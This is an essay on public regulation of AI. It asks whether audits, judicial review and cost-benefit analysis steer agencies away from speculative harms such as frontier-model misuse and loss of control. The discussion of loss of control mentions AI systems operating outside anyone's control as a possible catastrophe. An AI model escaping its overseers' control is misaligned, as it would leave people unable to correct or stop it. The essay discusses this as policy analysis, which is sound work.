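# Accountability demands and the choice between measurable and speculative AI harms in public regulation

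## What agencies answer for, and what makes an AI harm measurable

A regulatory agency is a public body that writes and enforces binding rules in a field such as air quality, drug safety or employment, using powers that a legislature has delegated to it. Most of the people who run it are not elected, so other public bodies have the right to make it explain itself. Courts hear challenges to its rules, auditors examine its spending and results, budget offices check its estimates, and legislators summon its leaders to testify.

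These agencies face harms from artificial intelligence (AI), some of which are much easier to count than others. A measurable harm has happened often enough for people to count it and trace it to a cause. A speculative harm has no record from which to estimate its frequency, though it may still be likely or severe. Some critics of oversight argue that the duty to justify every action pushes agencies towards measurable harms and away from speculative ones, including possible catastrophes. This supposed push is called the tilt here. Defenders of oversight reply that agencies should have to show evidence before they restrict anyone, and a third camp doubts that oversight matters much compared with politics and the wording of statutes.

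### Accountability and its three main demands

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the word's meaning when it is used, as it often is, as general praise for honest government. The actor, here an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, either formal, such as a fine or a veto over a decision, or informal, such as bad publicity. Publishing data does not meet the definition, because no particular body has to look at it. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this relationship accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, which cannot sensibly be said to have bad effects, as the mechanism can.

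Accountability in this sense looks backward, at what the actor has already done. But Bovens also observes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. Any tilt would work mainly through this anticipation. An official who has seen a court strike down a colleague's rule may choose a safer subject next time, and courts don't review rules that were never written.

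Audits are the most routine accountability demand. National audit offices and inspectors general examine agencies year after year, and several audit offices now have mandates to assess efficiency and effectiveness as well as whether spending was honest and lawful. An agency can show lawful spending with receipts, but to show effectiveness it needs some indicator of results, such as complaints resolved or injuries prevented. Auditors can usually only expose problems and recommend changes, so agencies come under pressure when a legislature takes up the findings.

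In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency acted within its powers and gave adequate reasons. A company or campaign group that objects to a rule typically brings the case. In the United States, the test of the agency's reasoning and evidence is called arbitrary-and-capricious review, and an agency that fails it can lose a rule that took years to write. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts apply detailed standards from statutes and precedent.

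Cost-benefit analysis compares the effects of a proposed rule, in money where possible, to see whether the benefits justify the costs. US agencies prepare these analyses under Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4, a White House guidance document. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews them for major rules. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, points out that the circular covers only formal rulemaking, a fraction of what agencies do. OIRA acts before a rule takes effect, so on a strict reading of Bovens its review is partly control rather than accountability. The review still has the main elements of accountability, because the agency must justify a draft it has already written, and OIRA asks questions and can send the draft back.

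### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applications, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The software passes 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%), so women pass at three-fifths the rate of men. An investigator looking for the cause can resubmit the same applications with only the applicant's sex changed and see whether the results differ. A court or an auditor can repeat every step using the employer's records.

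The contrasting example is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, or it might escape its developer's control. Neither harm has a record of cases, but researchers can measure some of the steps that would lead to one, and they have done so carefully for biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. So few people succeeded that the trial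 could not rule out a real effect. A pooled analysis estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Results from computer-based tests were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator who wanted to measure how much AI helps could pick either result, but neither gives the frequency of attacks, which also depends on how many people would try, what materials they could get and whether anyone stopped them. Both studies also tested only the models available at the time. The laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, which developers have since replaced.

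Loss of control is even harder to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in the *International AI Safety Report* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. They also report that some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think the whole scenario is implausible.

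### Four properties that people run together

Arguments about AI policy often set "near-term" harms against "long-term" ones. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) shows that these labels mix how advanced the AI is with when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. This confusion has derailed debates. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon.

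Agencies can usefully assess a harm by whether it is measurable, near-term, probable and severe. "Certainty" combines measurability and probability, which need to be separated because a harm can be very likely, or even under way, while nobody has good figures for it.

| Case | Measurable? | Near-term? | Probable? | Severe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool rejects women | Yes | Yes | Yes, already happening | Serious for each applicant, not lethal |
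| Air pollution shortens lives | Yes, in population statistics | Partly; deaths spread over decades | Yes | Very, in total |
| Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery | Poorly; many cases, little data on prevalence | Yes | Yes, already happening | Varies by victim |
| Large asteroid hits Earth | Yes, roughly, from the crater record | Almost certainly not | No | Extreme |
| Frontier model helps cause a mass-casualty attack | No; only some of the steps | Possibly | Experts disagree | Extreme |
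| Frontier model escapes control | No | Experts disagree | Experts disagree | Up to human extinction |

A harm can be measurable without being immediate or visible in any single case. Even if no death certificate mentions fine particles, epidemiologists can estimate the toll of air pollution by comparing death rates in dirtier and cleaner places. Catastrophic asteroid impacts are improbable, but their frequency can be roughly estimated. The entry on criminal use comes from Bengio and colleagues, who find such harms well documented but systematic data on them scarce. This case helps separate two explanations for neglect that usually apply together, that a harm is hard to count and that it is remote. If agencies avoid whatever they cannot count, they should neglect this present-day harm as well as the remote ones. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) makes the related criticism that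 risk regulation works best on quantifiable problems and tends to overlook less quantifiable harms, often those that fall on marginalized people.

### Risk, uncertainty and the probabilities behind decisions

Economists have long disputed whether a harm without a record can have a probability. Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities into three types. The chance of throwing a six follows from the make-up of the die. The chance of a building burning down comes from counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no similar cases to count and can only estimate. Knight proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He allowed for every gradation between the extremes, and insisted that the manufacturer does form a probability, along with a separate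 judgment of how far to trust it.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years: "We simply do not know." People must act anyway, so they fall back on conventions. One is to treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, and largely ignore changes whose character they cannot foresee. Keynes was describing investors, who had no auditor or reviewing court to satisfy. People can evidently neglect what they cannot quantify even without accountability demands, so it is harder to blame those demands when an agency does the same.

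Later writers use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts cannot agree on probabilities, or say that none can be given. Phillips-Robins rejects the idea as incoherent for practical policymaking, drawing on Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they assigned a probability to everything. For example, someone who goes to a restaurant during an epidemic has in effect judged the danger small enough. The Dutch book argument is a more formal version. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an event happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not, spends $1.20, collects one dollar and loses 20 cents either way. Only prices that behave like probabilities, which here means adding up to one dollar, avoid such guaranteed losses.

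An obvious objection is that people can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker cannot refuse to decide, since doing nothing is also a choice. The social theorist Jon Elster raised a harder objection, which is that a political scientist could be pressed to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but who would act on it? Phillips-Robins responds that bad estimates call for better ones, backed by a qualitative argument.

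That seems right as advice, but the argument from action proves less than it appears to. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. An agency that adopts the rule because its expected benefits cover its costs must believe that it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least one in a thousand, and an agency that rejects the rule for failing that test must believe the cut is smaller. Either decision shows only whether the agency's estimate is above or below that threshold, and doesn't produce a figure that a court could examine.

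In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from a laboratory accident or an attack. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. An earlier study, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, also found a median of 0.3% among experts. The median rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. An OpenAI model did so by April 2025, years before most participants expected, yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. The surveys used different panels and definitions of an outbreak,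 so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a hostile budget examiner would ask why the estimate hadn't risen.

Modelling can put such estimates in the form that cost-benefit analysis requires. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgment and concludes that certain AI advances might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The increase equals 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. An auditor can check the arithmetic and question the inputs but cannot compare the result with a count of past cases, whereas the hiring tool's selection rates can be recomputed from the employer's files.

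### The claim in three parts

The charge against oversight combines three statements, and any of them could be false while the ones before it are true.

The first requirement is that accountability demands change what agencies work on. Evidence for this would include agencies shifting their effort after a new audit regime or a court defeat while similar agencies without one carried on as before, or internal records showing that officials dropped a project because they feared review. If agencies under heavy and light oversight chose much the same work, that would count against it. Agencies may also have limited room to change their work, since Phillips-Robins reports that around a third of US agency regulations result from explicit congressional requirements and that most of the others are routine updates. He adds that the planning duties in Executive Order 12866 appear to have little practical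 effect, so a formal demand does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

The change must also favour measurable harms. The best test is harms that have some of the four properties but not others. If agencies neglected harms that are present and common but badly counted, that would support the claim, especially if the neglect grew as oversight tightened. If they neglected only distant harms, counted or not, short political horizons would be the better explanation. Strict rules against uncounted catastrophes, written by agencies that face all three demands, would be direct evidence against the claim.

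Finally, the shift towards measurable harms must be bad. It might be an improvement if agencies do the most good by working on those harms, or if the demand for evidence stops them from imposing costly rules based on guesses. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. Evidence that the shift is bad would include disasters that agencies had set aside because they lacked numbers, and could have made less likely or less deadly at reasonable cost. Evidence that it is good would include expensive precautions against dangers that later research disproved. We can learn little from the mere absence of a catastrophe. If the yearly probability of a large human-caused outbreak is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is about 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still about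 86%.

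## The case that oversight steers agencies away from risks they cannot count

This case was developed mostly by historians, accounting scholars, political scientists and economists who studied how people work under scrutiny. Most of them were not writing about AI or catastrophes, but lawyers have since applied similar ideas to both. The combined argument is that officials defend themselves with numbers when outsiders can attack them, that staff move to countable work when overseers reward it, and that courts and reviewers examine the rules an agency writes but rarely ask about the rules it never wrote. By this argument, an agency worried about a frontier model has no figures to defend itself with, earns no credit for working on the risk and gets into little trouble for dropping it.

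### Exposed officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts' reliance on numbers is often a sign of weakness, although critics of technocracy often treat it as a sign of power. He restated the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), using American accountants as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants said that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, Porter thinks, because their profession was too weak and exposed to insist on its own discretion.

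His main example from government is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways in the United States. In 1936 Congress required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. Many members of the committees overseeing the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so the committees did not examine the figures closely. Then electric utilities and railroads began sending representatives to the hearings. The utilities saw public hydropower as interference with free enterprise, and the railroads competed with canals. Their representatives made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates. They seldom won, but the Corps found it much harder to justify a project by its own judgment.

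The Corps's fight with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, did more damage. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the project to the agency whose purpose, flood control or irrigation, would bring the greater benefit, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. The open fighting lasted more than a decade, and officials concluded that only uniform methods would prevent a repeat. Porter (2007) notes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that modern cost-benefit analysis developed in agencies like the Corps, where engineers practised it before economists did.

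This history explains how officials justify their projects. To explain which projects they choose, the argument must also assume that officials who expect a hostile examiner will avoid subjects for which they have no defensible method. The Corps is an awkward example because its critics drove it to measure dams better, not to abandon them. An agency under attack today might likewise learn to count more things. This assumption holds only for harms that better methods cannot quantify, which fairly describes a frontier model escaping control but not a flood.

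Officials trusted to use their discretion have also neglected risks. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected cattle and herds.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a related argument about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom judge the quality of the work itself, so they check records and internal controls, and organisations make themselves auditable by producing both. Power wrote that an organisation may keep this compliance paperwork separate from its real work, which continues much as before, or its staff may come to judge their own work by the auditors' categories. Audits can steer an agency away from risks it cannot count only if staff adopt those categories. If the paperwork stays separate, audits waste time without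 changing what the agency works on.

### Measured work displaces unmeasured work

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. Andrew Natsios, a former student of Wilson's who later ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), uses this scheme in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) to attack the auditors and budget officials who oversaw his agency. In his account, managers at the Social Security Administration can see both the work and the results, managers at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can see what inspectors do but not what the inspections achieve, and a police chief can see neither. Wilson warned that managers who can see both may "give most of their attention to more easily measured outcomes" and neglect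 the rest.

Agencies without visible results face a different problem. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, observes that a city's murder rate can rise through no fault of the police, so people judging a police force look for substitutes. They nearly always end up with measures of activity, such as response times and arrest rates, which may have no connection with crime. An agency asked to prove it had made an AI catastrophe less likely would be in the same position. It could report how many safety plans it had received and how many inspections it had done. Even an agency that kept working on the risk might then drift towards the parts that generate paperwork. US law encourages this by requiring agencies to report their performance "in an objective, quantifiable, and measurable form", according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative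 Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks for a principal, who can measure only one of them. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured work. In the case of oversight, the agent is the agency, the principal is its overseers, and the pay is its budget. The overseers cannot reward the second task directly because they cannot measure it, so they can encourage it only by rewarding the first task less.

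For an agent who does not mind risk, the best reward per unit of measured work is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work the agency drops for each extra unit of measured work, and it comes from the agency's costs of effort. The best reward is therefore the value of the extra work minus the value of what it displaces. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 3. If each extra unit of measured work displaces a quarter of a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. If it displaces a third of a unit, the best reward is zero. Above a third, the formula gives a negative number, but zero is still the best reward if the agency can freely do less measured work, because a penalty would then be no use. The best reward can be zero even when the measure is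 perfectly accurate.

The fraction can also be negative if doing one task makes the other easier. Staff who learn to test hiring software may get better at testing frontier models, in which case rewarding the measured work would help both. The case against oversight rests on the assumption that the two kinds of AI work compete, but whether they compete or support each other is a factual question.

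In this example, an agency divides ten units of staff between two tasks. This is the most competitive case, since each unit assigned to one task is lost to the other. A unit assigned to biased hiring tools prevents harm worth 1, and overseers can count the result. A unit assigned to catastrophic risk from frontier models is worth 3 on average across all possible outcomes, but nobody can observe that value. Without pressure from overseers, the agency splits its staff evenly.

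| Arrangement | Units on hiring tools | Units on frontier models | Output that overseers see | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, full effort | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Budget tied to measured output | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed budget, effort falls by a fifth | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Once the budget depends on measured output, an agency that cares only about its budget assigns all its staff to hiring tools. The overseers see measured output double but don't see that total value has halved.

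Holmstrom and Milgrom propose weakening the reward. Their proof uses a contractor whose punctuality a homeowner can measure but whose care and courtesy cannot be put in a contract. If the unmeasured qualities matter enough, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. But a contractor on a flat fee works less hard. In the example, an agency on a fixed budget that cuts its effort from ten units to eight still produces 16, more than the 10 it produces with a tied budget. The fixed budget produces more as long as the agency's effort stays above five units.

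That result depends entirely on the assumption that work on frontier models is worth 3 per unit. If it were worth 0.5, the even split would yield only 7.5 at full effort, and the overseers would be right to tie the budget to hiring tools. They have no record that would show which figure is correct, so anyone who asks them to relax their control is asking them to take the value of the unmeasured work on trust. Natsios says that the most easily measured foreign aid programmes do the least to transform a country, and the case against oversight depends on something similar being true of AI.

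Another remedy is to divide the tasks between different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the most measurable tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the least measurable in another, with weak ones. A legislature could do this by giving responsibility for frontier models to a separate office with a protected budget. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the multitask logic to US agencies and warns that splitting agencies is often not feasible. His prediction is also more careful than most, because it says agencies underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that also conflict with more measurable goals. This implies that an unmeasured task should not suffer if it takes nothing from the measured ones.

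### Reviewers examine what agencies do, and rarely what they leave undone

Targets and audits act mainly on work that an agency already does, but Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, is more concerned with work that it never starts. When a US agency proposes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to gather data, give reasons and let the public comment. Major rules also go to OIRA, and opponents of any rule can later sue. An agency that does nothing faces hardly any of this. Courts can order an agency to act if it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed action, but plaintiffs must prove so much that Livermore calls the power nearly a dead letter. Courts also defer heavily to agencies that turn down a petition for a new rule, although one refusal led to the Supreme Court's ruling on greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Opponents generally cannot challenge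 a rule as arbitrary on the grounds that the agency could have spent its time on something more valuable.

Reviewers can stop a bad rule but have little power to call for a missing one. An agency that writes an unnecessary rule on frontier models may therefore lose years of work in court, while an agency that fails to write a necessary one may face no formal questions until something goes wrong. Livermore concedes that this would do little harm if agencies regulated everything they could, since reviewers would only have to trim the excess. The economist William Niskanen believed agencies behave roughly this way, arguing that their heads always seek bigger budgets and mandates. Livermore considers this a caricature and believes that failures to act have added more to catastrophic risk than careless rules have. If he is right, better ways of valuing catastrophes will help only a little, because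 agencies calculate those values after they have chosen what to regulate.

Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act. Livermore's examples include letters about trans-fat labels on food, defibrillators in workplaces and off-centre car collisions, all addressing harms with long medical or accident records. Three examples out of twelve don't prove much, but they fit the view that an office trained in cost-benefit analysis will notice countable harms first.

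The asymmetry alone does not tilt agencies toward measurable harms, because it makes every new rule harder to write, including a rule on hiring software. A tilt also requires some other pressure on agencies to act on those harms, and that pressure usually exists. Rejected job applicants can sue, petition an agency or talk to journalists, whereas a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims who could do so. Livermore's own account of why agencies neglect catastrophic risks gives more weight to unclear mandates, electoral politics and human psychology than to the burden of review.

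### The argument applied to AI

Kaminski traces the neglect of unquantified AI harms to risk regulation, the legal tool that US and EU lawmakers have converged on. In AI, this mostly means assessing and reducing dangers in advance, for example through impact assessments. Regulators who use it tend to assume that people will adopt the technology and that their job is to fix the technology. They can also present political choices as technical ones.

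This supports the case against oversight less than it first appears to. Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation, and only one, which US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, is heavily quantitative. The others are public environmental assessment, a British practice of directing regulators' effort to the largest risks, and the voluntary risk management that the US standards institute NIST recommends to companies. Lawmakers also choose the tool before any auditor or court gets involved. Kaminski is mainly concerned with overlooked harms to marginalized people today, so the argument gives no reason to expect catastrophes to fare worse than other unquantified harms.

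In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. A black swan, in the writer Nassim Taleb's phrase, is an event with extreme effects that people struggle to predict but find easy to explain afterwards. Kolt found gaps in the US and EU proposals of the time on general-purpose models, the spread and misuse of AI, and slow damage to political institutions. To illustrate potential misuse, he cites an experiment in which researchers adapted a drug-discovery model to design chemical warfare agents, and it produced 40,000 in six hours. A draft of the EU AI Act would have exempted systems built for scientific research. Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to the worst outcomes.

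Kolt shows that the proposals had gaps, but not that accountability demands caused them. He offers other explanations, including a general human tendency to overlook rare events and, for the EU draft, possible lobbying. The EU has also narrowed the first gap since then. The Act it adopted in 2024 puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the officials who enforce those duties answer to courts and auditors like other officials.

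### Whether agencies follow their overseers

The weakest premise in the case is that agencies respond to their overseers more than to their mission, their staff's professional standards or public alarm. In the worked example, the agency cared only about its budget. But Livermore points out, against Niskanen, that agency heads do not earn more when their budgets grow, and that a larger mandate brings controversy that many would rather avoid. He names many influences on what agencies choose to work on: first courts, Congress and the White House, then interest groups, public opinion, internal reviews, agency culture and scientific bodies.

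Livermore also says that OIRA has very little influence over those choices. This makes his argument hard to combine with the multitask model, because reviewers with so little influence over the agenda could not skew it much. The two ideas are compatible only if officials drop projects because they expect trouble at review, and Livermore says merely that agencies "may occasionally" decline to pursue rules that they think would fail a cost-benefit test.

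Staff commitment to the agency's mission also complicates the model's remedy, a fixed budget, because the more staff care about the unmeasured task, the better the remedy works and the less the agency needs it. A fixed budget protects unmeasured work only if staff will do that work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they will, up to a point, and that within that limit they don't mind which task they do, so the smallest reward for one task is enough to shift all their effort to it. Real specialists do mind, and someone who joined an agency to prevent pandemics will give up that work only for a large reward or under a serious threat.

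An agency's mission can also lead it to favour work it can count. Biber reports that agency missions, inertia and the professional outlook of staff often stop agencies from finding better ways to measure their neglected goals. His main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of its other duties. Timber is easy to measure, but staff may also see producing it as their job, so the agency's preference for timber does not show that overseers caused it.

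Foreign aid has the same problem of mixed causes. Natsios reports that health programmes grew from about 6% of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008, while programmes for good governance and the rule of law, whose results are much harder to measure, received 8% in 2009. He blames the demand for measurable results, but also notes that health programmes appeal to the public and face no opposing lobby. He also describes a case in which USAID did not favour quick results, despite heavy pressure to show them. In late 2001, its health staff told him that a planned network of Afghan clinics would take six or seven years to show any measurable effect. The agency invested heavily in it anyway, and by 2008 the death rate among young children had fallen by 26%.

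Public alarm is harder to separate from oversight, because much of it reaches agencies through their overseers. Livermore mentions Flint, Michigan, where inaction over contaminated water brought harsh scrutiny. A legislator frightened by a new AI model can likewise summon an agency's head and ask what the agency is doing about it, without a count of past cases. An auditor would press the same official to show results on a list of performance indicators. The legislator could push the agency toward speculative harms and the auditor toward measurable ones, so its priorities would depend on which overseer its officials fear more.

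## The case that demanding measurable evidence is a proper limit on agencies

Defenders of oversight can accept that it steers agencies toward measurable harms and still approve of it. In their view, it is not legitimate for unelected officials to restrict people based on a guess, and oversight prevents this. They also argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to act on. Both arguments are stronger against bans and licences than against rules that make companies disclose what they know.

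### Reasons that people can check

When an agency must provide measurable evidence, the people it regulates can check and contest that evidence, as an employer can when figures are used to show that its hiring tool is biased. A company barred from releasing a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe has no figures to contest and cannot disprove the possibility. An official who may act on possibilities alone can justify almost any restriction, including one wanted for other reasons. The US Supreme Court responded to a similar worry in its 1980 Benzene decision, which required a workplace safety agency to find a significant risk before tightening an exposure limit.

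In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that policymakers who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, unlike someone who posts odds on a horse race. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their view, the duty to explain matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and run. People and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a disputed forecast.

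Taken literally, the principle would forbid many ordinary laws. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about AI entrenching discrimination and eroding social trust, and asks whether policies against those harms would meet the same standard. The principle is easier to defend as a sliding scale, where a rule that takes more from people needs better reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want stronger reasons when a measure restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. By that standard, an agency that applies a statute after public comment has more room to act than a president who relies on emergency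 powers.

### Why the probabilities are hard to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic. One is to count similar events, as car insurers do. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use, which is accurate enough for setting prices. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past events. People have proposed using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

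Another way is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists can estimate how often large ones hit, and they can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

The remaining basis for estimating extinction risk is personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan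 and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups worried about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not settle which forecaster to believe. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. But this is mostly a weakness of scores that average over all kinds of events. If someone gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million, about 300 of those forecasts would be enough to expose the error, because if the 1% figure were right, there would be a 95% probability that at least one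 of the 300 events had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at forecasting elections, or even other rare events, may not carry over to AI, and that objection is harder to answer.

The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls a risk speculative, rather than just uncertain, if its true level might be zero and more research could settle whether it is. By this definition, which is narrower than the one used here, nuclear war is not speculative. AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group concludes that AI risk and nuclear war differ only in degree. The difference is still large, since the top of the AI experts' middle range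 was 48 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for nuclear war on that site.

The group also compares Narayanan and Kapoor to commentators who thought in early 2020 that a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. The comparison is only partly fair, because the virus was already spreading in Wuhan and those who disagreed with the commentators were extrapolating from case counts. But it does illustrate the real mistake of treating a danger as absent because nobody can say how likely it is.

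Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that a regulator shouldn't base a costly rule on one of these numbers alone, but not that the risk is low. Their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk also lacks a reference class. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a moral judgment about which mistake is worse and doesn't follow from the statistics. Policymakers can also ask experts for something other than a probability, as *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends.

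### What a mistaken restriction costs

Governments have restricted new technology out of fear before and regretted it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in their Knight Institute essay that US officials, worried about criminals communicating in secret, restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that every product include a way in for the government. They also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The fear had some basis, since criminals do use encryption, but the restrictions would have harmed everyone else far more than officials expected.

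AI restrictions could do similar harm, because the same model that might help an attacker can also help a doctor or a programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the restrictions would be hard to maintain. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would need increasingly intrusive controls over what people may publish. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures are useful whether or not an attacker has AI, so an agency can justify them without estimating the AI risk.

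This argument from lost benefits is limited because the future benefits of AI are often as speculative as its harms, and an agency that demanded measured evidence of both would have to discount both. A few chosen cases also cannot establish how often alarms prove false. The public may overreact to some dreaded dangers, but scientists who warned about the ozone layer before anyone had detected the damage were right.

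### Precaution when either choice could be catastrophic

The best-known alternative to demanding evidence is the precautionary principle. Under most versions, governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, objects that the principle gives no guidance when going ahead and stopping could each lead to catastrophe, because it counts equally against both. For example, research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it, and AI might find cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

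Under maximin, a strict version of the precautionary principle, a regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001% chance of a hidden defect that harms millions. If the defect would harm five million people, the expected number harmed is only 50, yet a regulator following maximin would reject the drug. In a pandemic, no policy eliminates the worst outcome, so a regulator can't use maximin to choose a policy or decide how much to spend. A regulator could apply the principle only to dangers above some threshold of plausibility, but setting the threshold requires the probabilities that the principle was meant to make unnecessary.

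More limited forms of precaution avoid some of these problems. The objection also applies to a strict demand for evidence. If both regulating and not regulating could end in catastrophe, putting the whole burden of proof on regulation favors not regulating without comparing the dangers.

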